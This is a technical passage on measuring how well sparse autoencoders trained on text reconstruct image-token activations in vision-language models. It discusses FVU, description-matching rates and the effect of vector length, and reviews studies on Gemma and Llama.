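$$\text{FVU}_\ell = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i^\ell - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i^\ell \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i^\ell - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^\ell \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^\ell$ is the average activation of the group. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the group's average every time. Values above 1 are possible, and they mean the SAE did worse than that guess.

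FVU can be low even when the SAE reconstructs most tokens badly, because its sums give long vectors most of the weight. Suppose 99 tokens have length 1 and an error of 40% of their squared length, and one token is 57 times as long with an error of 0.1%. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, the pooled FVU is 1.3%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar case in a vision model, where the longest patch activation was 57 times the median. Total FVU was 0.013, but FVU on the image content was 0.343. In a version of the model with register tokens (spare positions that take over the role of such outliers), the longest activation was only 1.7 times the median, and the two figures were 0.43 and 0.44. Reporting the median error per token alongside the pooled FVU would reveal the problem.

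### Matching descriptions to the image

Low error and a sparse code don't show that the active features have anything to do with the picture. The matching rate is meant to test this. Venhoff and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 examples, layer by layer:

1. Apply the layer's SAE to all the image tokens of one image.
2. Drop every feature that is active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text dataset from which the descriptions were written.
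3. From the remaining features, take the three with the strongest activation on any image token.
4. Show GPT-4o the three descriptions and ask whether any of them strongly matches a concept in the image.

The matching rate is the share of images for which the answer is yes. The test also covers the text-only activations, but not the text tokens that accompany the image, where a match could simply come from the wording of the question.

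The frequency filter is meant to remove features that are active on almost anything and have no clear interpretation, but it can also remove useful ones. People appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs, so the filter would remove a feature that was correctly active on every person.

The "any of three" rule makes it fairly easy for an image to count as a match by chance. If an irrelevant description has a 10% chance of seeming to fit a typical photograph, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one seems to fit is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. With a 20% chance each, it is 49%. Broad descriptions such as "outdoor scenes" would seem to fit by chance much more often than "Brexit". The actual rate of chance matches depends on the judge and the descriptions, and one could estimate it by showing the judge each image with another image's descriptions.

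Kravets and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge, with descriptions from Neuronpedia, and don't mention a frequency filter when describing their steps. Rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly. Checking the judge against people would help. Krojer and colleagues did this for a related task, in which GPT-5 judged whether words fitted a marked region of an image. It agreed with the human majority in 84% of 1,020 cases.

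The rate also covers very little of the image, because it uses only the strongest activations and these tend to come from the same few places. For Gemma-2-2B-it with a CLIP encoder, Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations across all layers came from an average of only about 5 of the 256 tokens per image. With DINOv2, the average was about 9. Tokens with longer vectors have an advantage, because doubling a vector roughly doubles its feature strengths. A match also doesn't have to be in the right place, so a "cat" feature counts even if it is active on a patch of sofa. Kravets and colleagues measure location separately by checking whether the most active token lies inside the object's bounding box.

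### A small example

For example, suppose an SAE for a three-dimensional space has two features, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Each feature's score is the matching entry of the input vector, the threshold is 1, and there are no offsets. The table gives the results for four vectors. Relative error is the squared error divided by the input vector's squared length.

| Vector | Active features | Squared error | Relative error | Cosine similarity to reconstruction |
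|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 0.973 |
| (12, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 2.6% | 0.987 |
| (0.3, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 0.095 | 100% | undefined |
| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 9 | 100% | undefined |

The first three vectors point in the same direction. Making the vector four times as long raises the squared error eightfold. It also adds a feature, because the entry of 2 now passes the threshold. The longer vector's relative error is half as large, even though it looks like a worse fit by squared error and feature count. The shortened vector has the lowest squared error in the table, although the SAE reconstructs none of it. Only the last vector has a direction that the dictionary lacks, and it has the same feature count as the shortened vector.

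An activation's length alone changes both raw error and feature counts, so anyone comparing image tokens with text should also report fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or cosine similarity. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on vision encoders, reports FVU, cosine similarity and feature counts. Cosine similarity ignores errors in length, so it should be reported with FVU. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original text activations. A reconstruction with the right direction and 90% of the length would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative squared error of 1%.

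FVU and cosine similarity don't remove the effect of length entirely. They correct the units of the error, but the SAE has still computed its code from a vector of the wrong length. A JumpReLU feature is active when $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i > \theta_i$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ its offset. If $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $s$ times as long, the condition becomes

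$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} > \frac{\theta_i - b_i}{s}$$

As $s$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the limit, every feature whose encoder row points even slightly towards $\mathbf{x}$ is active. For a vector unrelated to the dictionary, that would be about half of the features, or roughly 8,000 of 16,384.

In the toy example, the extra feature improved the fit because the two directions were at right angles. Real features overlap, so an extra active feature can make the reconstruction worse. Suppose two directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, each feature's score is the inner product of its direction with the vector, and the threshold is again 1. A vector of length 1.5 along $\mathbf{d}_1$ has scores of 1.5 and 0.9, so only the first feature is active and the reconstruction is perfect. At length 3, the scores are 3 and 1.8, so both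 features are active. The reconstruction then has an extra $1.8\,\mathbf{d}_2$, and the relative error rises from zero to 36%. A vector can therefore have a high raw error, a high relative error and many active features just because it is too long, even if its direction is familiar.

### How long image tokens are

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured average lengths at the input of four vision-language models, after the adapter.

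| Model | Image tokens | Word embeddings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

For the same relative error, raw error grows with the square of the vector's length. If image token vectors were 37 times as long as text token vectors, their raw error would be almost 1,400 times as high. The lengths also vary a lot within a model. In LLaVA-1.5, their standard deviation, 45.58, is larger than their mean.

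Krojer and colleagues measured the lengths of token vectors across the layers for nine combinations of three frozen language models and three vision encoders. Image vectors were longer than text vectors in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100. With OLMo-7B, neither kind went much above 1,000, but with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B, some image vectors exceeded 100,000. DINOv2 produced the longest vectors with every language model. The longest vector appeared at the input in the LLaMA3 models and at layer 24 in the OLMo and Qwen2 models.

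They also checked whether a few extreme entries made the vectors so long. In the longest token vector of each model, the entries followed a roughly Gaussian distribution, so the length was spread across the whole vector. Treating it as a vector multiplied by a constant is therefore a reasonable approximation, at least for those tokens.

The difference can last through many layers because of where language models normalise. Before each attention or MLP part uses a vector, the model rescales it to a standard length, but it then adds the part's output to the original, unscaled vector. The size of the update therefore doesn't depend on the size of the vector. Li and colleagues derive how far one update turns a vector $\mathbf{h}$. If the update has length $C$ and forms an angle $\phi$ with $\mathbf{h}$, the vector turns by an angle $\theta$ with

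$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert_2 + C\cos\phi}$$

An update of length 1 at a right angle would turn a word embedding of length 1.08 by 43 degrees and an image token of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that updates have the same length and angle for both kinds of token, but the measurements mostly agree with it. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their input state through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. One exception is Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary. Its image and text tokens changed at similar rates, even though Li and colleagues measured lengths of 64 for the visual vocabulary and 1.38 for words.

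Because of the same normalisation, the model's attention and MLP parts take in a rescaled vector and respond mainly to its direction. The SAE takes in the residual stream itself, so the vector's length directly affects the SAE's code. A layer could therefore process an image token whose vector is very long without trouble, while the SAE for that layer fails to reconstruct it.

An SAE can reconstruct long vectors well if its training data contain them. In *Beyond Semantics*, an SAE trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 had an FVU of 0.176 over all image tokens and 0.042 on those with unusually long vectors, for which it used about half as many features. Reconstruction problems arise when an SAE applies thresholds and offsets fitted to text activations to vectors of a very different size.

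### Length as an explanation of the published curves

Nobody appears to have tested how much of the published difference between image and text curves comes from length. Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. both report raw squared error and active fractions, but not FVU, cosine similarity or a comparison at matched lengths.

Differences in vector length could plausibly explain much of why image tokens appear to approach text tokens in later layers. Li and colleagues note that the residual stream tends to get longer with depth. Text tokens start short, so their lengths can grow many times over, while a long image token changes little in proportion. The ratio of image to text lengths would then fall from layer to layer, and so would the gaps in raw error and feature count, even if the image tokens' directions became no more like those of text. The curves for Gemma have roughly this shape, with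 image tokens approaching text only in later layers. Kravets and colleagues found no such approach for Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary adapter, and the closely related LLaMA3-8B is one of the models in which Krojer and colleagues measured the most extreme lengths.

This is far from proof. Krojer and colleagues used a three-layer adapter and different training data, and none of the published lengths are for Gemma 2. In the baseline model that Li and colleagues trained with an ordinary adapter, image tokens had clearly longer vectors than text tokens throughout. The matching rate is also harder to explain by vector length, since there is no particular reason why shortening a vector would move the right descriptions to the top.

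The closest experiments change the length of image tokens but don't use SAEs. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that image tokens were consistently longer than text tokens across layers. They then multiplied the image tokens by 0.01 before passing them to the language model. After this scaling, the early layers changed image tokens about as much as they change text tokens, but the model understood the images less well. Li and colleagues instead trained models with an extra normalisation step after the adapter that gave image tokens the average length of a word embedding. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results were mixed until the researchers also corrected for the very small gradients that the step produces. A model can evidently work well with short image tokens if it is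 trained with them.

Neither experiment shows what would happen to an SAE's measurements. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a text-only test, rose from 45.2 to 53.2, so the training must have changed the language model's own weights. An SAE made for the original weights would no longer match the model.

A direct test would take little compute and wouldn't involve the model. One could copy the stored image activations at each layer, rescale the copies to the typical length of text activations at that layer, and pass only the copies through the SAE. If the gap in FVU and feature count closed, length was the cause, but if it remained, the directions are probably different. The test is limited because, as with the steering vectors discussed earlier, rescaling can't restore components that all text activations share and an image token lacks.

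### The error that remains on text

Image tokens shouldn't be expected to reach zero reconstruction error, because text tokens don't either. Gao and colleagues found that error falls with dictionary size along a power law plus a constant, so it levels off above zero however large the dictionary gets. Engels and colleagues start from this finding and call the part of text activations that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter".

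To find out what remains, they use the linear map from activation to error described earlier, here written $B$. The size of the part of the error that it can't predict is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{x}\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $\mathbf{x}$ that the sum explains. As dictionaries grow, the predictable part shrinks while the unpredictable part hardly changes in the middle layers, so Engels and colleagues think the predictable part contains the features that small dictionaries miss. Their fitted curves suggest that some of it would remain even in very large ones.

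Two further tests suggest that the unpredictable part of the error differs in kind from the predictable part. In the first, Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, while the one for the unpredictable part left 59% and had features that were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. The second test checked whether a linear function of the activation could predict a vector's squared length, as it should if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features of the activation. This worked almost perfectly for whole activations and noticeably less well for the unpredictable error. Engels and colleagues conclude that this error probably isn't made of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Some of it may consist of non-linear functions of features, which no SAE of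 this type could learn.

The floor varies with the text. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error from token to token, depending on the SAE. Some kinds of text are reliably harder to reconstruct than others, so the choice of comparison text affects how well the SAE seems to reconstruct images. Venhoff and colleagues wrote a text-only version of each example, which is a sensible comparison because it has the same subject as the image.

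A token's position also affects reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every passage because Gemma Scope's developers had found early tokens easier to reconstruct. In Venhoff and colleagues' setup, the image tokens and the text-only version begin right after the start-of-text token, while the text that accompanies an image starts after position 256. Position could therefore explain some of the difference between the two text curves, and it may make image tokens easier to reconstruct than the text that follows them.

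### Reading error and feature count together

The sensible reference for "low" and "few" is text at the same layer, with error measured as FVU. There are four combinations.

| Error | Active features | Most likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | The dictionary describes the token about as well as it describes text | Do the descriptions fit the image? |
| Low | Many | The SAE has used enough directions to approximate almost any vector | Does the fit survive with fewer features? |
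| High | Few | Most of the vector lies outside the dictionary or below the thresholds | Is the token unusually short? Does gradient pursuit do better? |
| High | Many | The encoder has activated features that don't add up to the vector | Does the gap close at the typical length of text? |

Reconstruction is evidence that an image token resembles text only when the error is low and few features are active. Low error with many active features can look like a good result if only the error is plotted, so Venhoff and colleagues also plotted the fraction of features that were active. They found high error with many active features in the early layers, but a vector with much too large a norm would produce the same pattern. A strict TopK SAE always activates the same number of features, so only its error is informative.

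The average error and feature count can also match a row of the table that describes few of the individual tokens. Fan and colleagues sorted the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and similar models into groups and found that only about 60% carried information about the particular image. The rest were almost identical from one image to the next. Removing the largest group of uninformative tokens, about 30% of the total, raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Suppose the SAE had an error of 15% on the informative 60%, the same as on text, and 90% on the rest. The average error would be 45%, which suggests a moderate misfit on all tokens, although neither group has an error close to that. Plotting error against feature count for each token would show the two clusters.

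## Layer-by-layer measurements on image tokens

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the first sign that text features carry over to images. They trained three SAEs on text alone, using the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On text, they explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. The researchers examined four features most closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science, and all four were also active on relevant images.

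Templeton and colleagues call image activations "dramatically" off-distribution for the SAEs. They count the result among their reasons for optimism about the method, but warn that it is very preliminary. The evidence on images consists of examples for the four features, which the researchers had picked for their straightforward interpretations. Their more systematic check, in which Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature against its description, used only text.

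Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as input, so its training presumably included them and may have taught it to reuse text features for images. A model trained only on text might not do so. Because all three SAEs read the same layer, they couldn't show where in the model the overlap between text and images begins.

### Classifying images with text features

In *Are SAE Features from the Base Model Still Meaningful to LLaVA?*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared layers of LLaVA-Gemma, a vision-language model that Intel built from the first-generation Gemma 2B. They used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the base language model, each with 16,384 features. Their images came from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and they used 100 images per class. After removing every feature that occurred more than 1,000 times, they looked for features that images of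 the same class had in common. The table gives the most common one for three classes, with the number of images out of 100 in which it occurred.

| Layer | Dolphin | Skyscraper | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | The book *The Blue Zones* (25) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Weather conditions (24) |
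| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Aerial activities and operations (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | Buildings and structures (87) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The descriptions generally fit better at layers 10 and 12 than at layers 0 and 6, but some were still wrong. For example, the second most common feature for clouds at layer 10 was described as being about skin ageing. The counts don't show how specific the features are, since a feature found in 88 dolphin images could have occurred in 912 other images and still passed the filter.

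At layer 12, a feature described as "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure" occurred in 89 of the 100 cloud images. Presumably the feature responds to clouds in general, or to the word "cloud", and the text passages that activated it most strongly happened to be about computing. The photographs did activate a related text feature, but someone who relied on the description would have wrongly concluded that the model interpreted them as images of computing infrastructure.

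Chen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from its SAE features. Features from layer 10 worked better than those from layers 6 and 17. The best results nearly matched the model's vision encoder, which scored 0.85 on macro F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall and averages over classes). A linear classifier on the model's activations at the end-of-image token scored only 0.48. The SAE features came from all 576 image tokens, while this classifier used only one, so the gap is weak evidence about SAEs.

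Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, extended the test to Gemma Scope and PaliGemma 2, Google's vision-language model built on Gemma 2. They classified CIFAR-100 images, 102 types of flower and 20 Indian dishes. For each image, they summed each feature's strength over all tokens, recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting list. This on-off code gave the best results overall, as it had for text. They describe the investigation as preliminary.

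Classification accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents images the way it represents text. A classifier only needs features that differ consistently between classes, and it doesn't use their descriptions. If the feature for cooking recipes and server deployment were active on images of dolphins and little else, a classifier could use it to identify dolphins. Even a dictionary of random directions would preserve many of the differences between images. High accuracy therefore shows only that the SAE's code retains information about the image. In both studies, the language model had also been trained on images after its text-only training, so the SAEs no longer matched it exactly.

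### Late convergence in a frozen Gemma model

Venhoff and colleagues kept the language model, Gemma-2-2b-it, frozen and trained only the linear adapter of about 2.4 million weights that connects CLIP to it. They first trained the adapter for one pass over 595,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, each rewritten as a request to describe the image and a reply. They then trained it for three passes over the 665,000 instruction examples used for LLaVA-1.5, at a learning rate 50 times lower.

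The resulting model was better at conversation than at detailed description. On LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers about images, it scored 63.7 for conversation, ahead of the first LLaVA (54.7) and LLaVA-1.5 (54.4), but 35.4 for detailed description, behind both (44.2 and 55). On the perception half of MME, a broad test of vision-language models, it scored 920, a little above the first LLaVA (832) and far below LLaVA-1.5 (1,506). The model was competent enough to be worth probing, but its image tokens may have carried less fine detail than those of a stronger model.

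The 5,000 examples used for reconstruction error and active fraction gave 1.28 million image tokens at each layer, so sampling noise should be negligible. The examples came from the instruction dataset used to train the adapter. That probably matters little for an adapter this simple, but a held-out set would have been better.

In the early layers, image tokens had higher reconstruction error and more active features than text tokens. Both measures fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the matching rate climbed steeply. All three converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image representations are "fully mapped" onto the language model's features by that layer and misaligned with them before it. They also suggest that the middle-to-late layers naturally match the vision encoder's output better than the early layers do, which raises the question of whether adapters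 should feed images into the first layer. They presented the work in June 2025 at a peer-reviewed workshop at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

The strongest evidence is that the matching rate agrees with the other two measures, because a change in vector length could lower both error and feature count but is less likely to improve the descriptions at the same depth.

### How much the Gemma result supports

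The measurements cannot establish that the representation is "fully mapped." If each of the 256 image tokens had about 60 active features, an image would produce about 15,000 feature activations at every layer. The matching rate uses only the three strongest features, so a high rate shows only that at least one of them is relevant to the picture. The other active features could still be unrelated to it.

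Venhoff and colleagues also don't report a control with mismatched images and descriptions. Their text-only examples show what match rate to expect when the input is text about the image, but not when the features are irrelevant. That chance rate may well change with depth. If early features mostly describe punctuation or fragments of words, almost no photograph will match them, whereas later features for topics and objects will sometimes match by chance. Part of the steep rise could come from this difference between dictionaries, which a mismatched control at every layer would measure directly.

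The mismatch between the base model's SAEs and the instruction-tuned model is probably a minor problem on ordinary text. *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that most SAEs work on both versions of a model. However, the SAEs in that study were generally bad at reconstructing activations with unusually high norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. If Gemma's image tokens also have unusually high norms, the mismatch could raise error more on image tokens than on text, and the text-only baseline wouldn't correct for that. Kissane and colleagues also found that SAEs did not transfer on the first-generation Gemma 2B, the model behind Chen and colleagues' LLaVA-Gemma, so there is reason to be careful with the descriptions in the table above.

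Gemma Scope 2 now makes an exact match possible. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B accepts only text, so one could freeze it and train an adapter in the same way.

Even if the convergence is real, it has more than one possible explanation. By layer 18, an image token's residual stream is the sum of the adapter's original vector and about 36 outputs from attention and MLP blocks. Gemma learned to compute those outputs from text, so they may look like text whatever the input. Adding them could make an image token resemble text even if the adapter's vector is still as unlike text as it was at the start.

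This kind of accumulation would lower FVU, because the foreign part would make up a shrinking share of the total. It shouldn't lower the raw squared error, because the SAE would still fail to reconstruct the foreign part. Venhoff and colleagues found that raw error fell, so accumulation alone can't explain their result. Either the layers cancel some of the original vector, or the SAEs activate fewer wrong features at greater depth. The SAEs could do this even if the original vector didn't change, provided later SAEs have higher thresholds, as they might if text activations have larger norms in later layers. Reporting both raw error and FVU would help to tell these cases apart.

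An image token at layer 18 has already passed through the earlier layers, which may have produced its resemblance to text. So the measurements also don't show that later layers naturally match the vision encoder's output. Comparing that output with layer 18 directly would require training an adapter that inserts image tokens there. Image tokens may also fit the early layers better than the SAEs suggest, since Krojer and colleagues found most image tokens interpretable at every layer by comparing them with stored text activations.

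### Convergence in Gemma but not in Llama

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements on nine pairings of a vision encoder with a frozen language model. They used Venhoff and colleagues' training setup and trained each pairing both with and without VISTA's penalty on SAE error. The adapters trained without the penalty show whether image tokens come to resemble text even when training doesn't directly reward the resemblance. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, the last two trained without captions, and the language models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

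In both Gemma models, reconstruction error and the number of active features on image tokens were high in the early layers and approached text levels only in the final ones. The matching rate improved gradually with depth. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the image and text curves met only near the end of the network, noticeably later than layer 18. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for the general pattern of convergence than for convergence at any particular layer.

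In Llama-3.1-8B, the measurements on image tokens never approached those on text tokens. Error and feature counts stayed high through all 32 layers, and the matching rate stayed low. Kravets and colleagues conclude that late convergence does not occur in all language models.

The benchmark scores put this result in context. The table covers models trained without the penalty, and all scores except MME are percentages.

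| Study | Encoder | Language model | GQA | POPE accuracy | POPE precision | POPE recall | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | CLIP | Gemma 2 2B | 39.6 | 72.6 | 68.1 | 84.9 | 920 |
| Kravets and colleagues | CLIP | Gemma 2 2B | 43.0 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 994 |
| Kravets and colleagues | DINOv2 | Gemma 2 2B | 43.5 | 76.6 | 88.2 | 61.5 | 942 |
| Kravets and colleagues | DINOv2 | Gemma 2 9B | 47.4 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 79.2 | 1,171 |
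| Kravets and colleagues | DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 85.1 | 1,015 |

The models in the first two rows combine the same encoder and language model and had nearly the same training, yet they behave differently. The correct answer on POPE is yes for half the questions. The reported precision and recall imply that Venhoff and colleagues' model answered yes to about 62% of them and Kravets and colleagues' model to about 43%. Since adapters trained in nearly the same way can differ this much, a difference of a few layers in where the curves meet may not be meaningful.

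On POPE, the Llama model did exactly as well as Gemma 2 2B with the same encoder, and well above the 50% expected from guessing. (GQA is less informative because a model can guess many of the answers from the wording of the question.) Llama was clearly using the images, although its image tokens never came to look like text by any of the three SAE measures. A language model can therefore use the information in image tokens even when a fixed SAE fits them poorly.

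### Why Llama might differ

Kravets and colleagues think Llama's internal representation is harder for an adapter to target without guidance. That may be right, but Gemma and Llama differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

One possible explanation for the difference between Llama and Gemma is the SAEs themselves. The high feature counts imply that Kravets and colleagues used the converted form of the Llama Scope SAEs, which has a threshold in place of TopK. That threshold was chosen after training to suit text, so it might handle unfamiliar vectors worse than Gemma Scope's thresholds, which were learned for each feature during training. The two suites also differed in training text and dictionary size. Both were trained on base models and tested on instruction-tuned ones, so that mismatch could explain the difference only if it was worse for one model than the other.

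When Kravets and colleagues trained the adapter with VISTA's penalty, however, the same Llama SAEs reconstructed image tokens well, and the matching rate rose to about Gemma's level. The dictionaries must therefore contain usable directions and descriptions for image content, at least when the adapter has learned to produce vectors that suit them.

Vector length could explain both findings. If the image-token vectors were as long as those Krojer and colleagues measured in LLaMA3-8B, far too many features would pass a threshold fitted to text. VISTA's penalty uses raw squared error, so unlike ordinary training, it strongly pushes the adapter toward shorter vectors.

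The ordinary Llama adapters may also have been poorly trained. With DINOv2, adding the penalty raised the GQA score from 41.0 to 51.6. The penalty doesn't change which functions a linear adapter can compute, so an adapter at least that good was possible without it, but ordinary training didn't produce one. It is unclear whether a better adapter's image tokens would have looked more like text.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, trained the Llama Scope SAEs further on activations from LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with Llama-3.1-8B. They used 50,000 image-question pairs and trained separate sets of SAEs on the image tokens, the text tokens and both together. FVU averaged 0.037 across layers for the SAEs trained on image tokens and 0.005 for those trained on text tokens. SAEs that started from random weights and trained on both kinds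 of token reached 0.050, so most of the good fit could have come from the new training rather than the original SAEs.

The distance the directions moved is more informative. Training on text tokens left them close to the originals at every layer, while training on image tokens rotated them far in the early layers and much less in the later ones. This suggests that Llama's late layers represent images along directions close to those for text, much as Gemma's do. That is hard to reconcile with Kravets and colleagues' finding of no convergence at any depth.

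The two results may not conflict, because LLaVA-MORE's language model was trained on images, while Kravets and colleagues kept theirs frozen. The measurements also differ. Naghashyar and colleagues varied the learning rate by layer, which would itself affect how far the directions moved. And if a long vector already points along familiar directions, an SAE with the original thresholds could reconstruct it badly, while further training could fix the problem by adjusting the encoder and changing the directions very little. That would reconcile the studies, but neither tests it.

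Vector length seems the most likely single cause of the difference between Gemma and Llama, since it accounts for the dense codes, the high error and the effect of the penalty. The evidence is circumstantial, however, because Kravets and colleagues don't separate the effects of the language model, the SAEs, the adapter and the length of its vectors. Rescaling the stored image activations, as described earlier, would test the effect of length. Running two independently trained SAE suites on the same Llama activations would test the effect of the dictionaries, and retraining the adapter with several learning rates would show whether the failure depends on how well the adapter was trained.

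### Speech and soft prompts

The same measurements would work on any input that reaches a language model as vectors. We have not found a test of this kind for speech or soft prompts, though researchers have used SAEs on speech in other ways.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system whose language model is based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers trained new SAEs at several layers on about 250 million tokens from a speech dataset, with 16,384 features and 50 active per token. They sorted each feature's strongest activations by whether they occurred on text or on speech, and described the speech ones from short audio clips. This can find features that text and speech share. But the SAEs' training data included speech, so a good fit to speech wouldn't show that speech resembles text. *Sparse Autoencoders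 for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) also trains an SAE inside a speech model, to control the emotion in the voice.

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that engineers optimise directly so that a frozen language model performs some task well. The vectors don't have to correspond to words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes interpreting them by finding the nearest tokens in the model's vocabulary. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a second model to put soft prompts into words. Its descriptions kept 32% of the original performance on average when used as ordinary prompts, so either the translator missed much of what the vectors did or words couldn't express it.

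Soft prompts would be a good comparison for images, because the language model stays frozen and no vision encoder is involved. One could also compare each soft prompt with a written prompt for the same task. If the soft prompt's SAE error started high and approached that of text around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, this would suggest that late convergence is something the model does to unfamiliar vectors in general. If only image tokens converged, the cause would more likely be what the adapter learned from pictures and captions.

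## Tests on models changed by further training

Most vision-language models don't keep the language model frozen. Even the frozen model that Venhoff and colleagues probed was instruction-tuned, while their SAEs came from its base version. Interpreting such probes therefore requires knowing how much a model can change in training before its old SAE no longer describes it. Text is the best test, because researchers can run the same passage through both versions of the model. If the old SAE still reconstructs text in the changed model, a poor fit on image tokens probably comes more from the images than from the new weights.

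### From base model to chat model

Kissane and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2024. They trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the same middle layer and the same public text collection, the Pile. Each SAE had about 131,000 features. They then applied both to the instruct model to compare the base SAE with the one trained on that model.

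They measured explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU, and also how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. For the second measure, they put the SAE's reconstructions in place of the layer's activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the loss on the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with zeros in their place. The table gives the results on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with and without the few tokens whose activations have extreme norms.

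| SAE | Extreme-norm tokens | Active features | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | left out | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% | 1,327 |
| Native | left out | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% | 1,054 |
| Base | included | 170 | 98.38% | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Base, tuned on 5 million tokens | included | 86 | 98.75% | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Native | included | 101 | 99.01% | 69.4% | 1,054 |

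In the first two rows, the base SAE looks clearly worse by explained variance but almost as good by loss recovered. Much of this disagreement comes from the baseline used to scale loss recovered. Replacing the layer with zeros raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any usable reconstruction recovers well over 90% of the difference. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic. Comparing the unrecovered loss and the unexplained variance is more informative, and the base SAE is worse on both by fairly similar proportions. Its unrecovered loss is about a sixth higher (1.15% rather than 0.99%), and its unexplained variance is about a quarter higher (39.1% rather than 30.8%).

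The rest of the disagreement is real, because explained variance weights every part of an activation by its size, while the loss depends only on what affects the prediction of the next token. On the smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations than the native SAE did (59.2% against 76.1%) but recovered more of the loss (97.64% against 95.75%).

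Explained variance can depend more on the kind of text than on the change of model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 50 instructions, the native SAE explained 54.4% of the variance on the answers, 15 points less than on the Pile. The base SAE explained 49.7%. The native SAE's 15-point drop was larger than its advantage over the base SAE on either kind of text. Tests of an old dictionary on a new model should therefore hold the text constant, so that an effect of the text isn't mistaken for an effect of the model, or vice versa.

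### Tokens with extreme norms

Kissane and colleagues left out some tokens because the SAEs reconstructed them so badly. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, these were the 0.22% of tokens with activation norms more than about three times the average. Just over half were start-of-text tokens, and most of the others were newlines.

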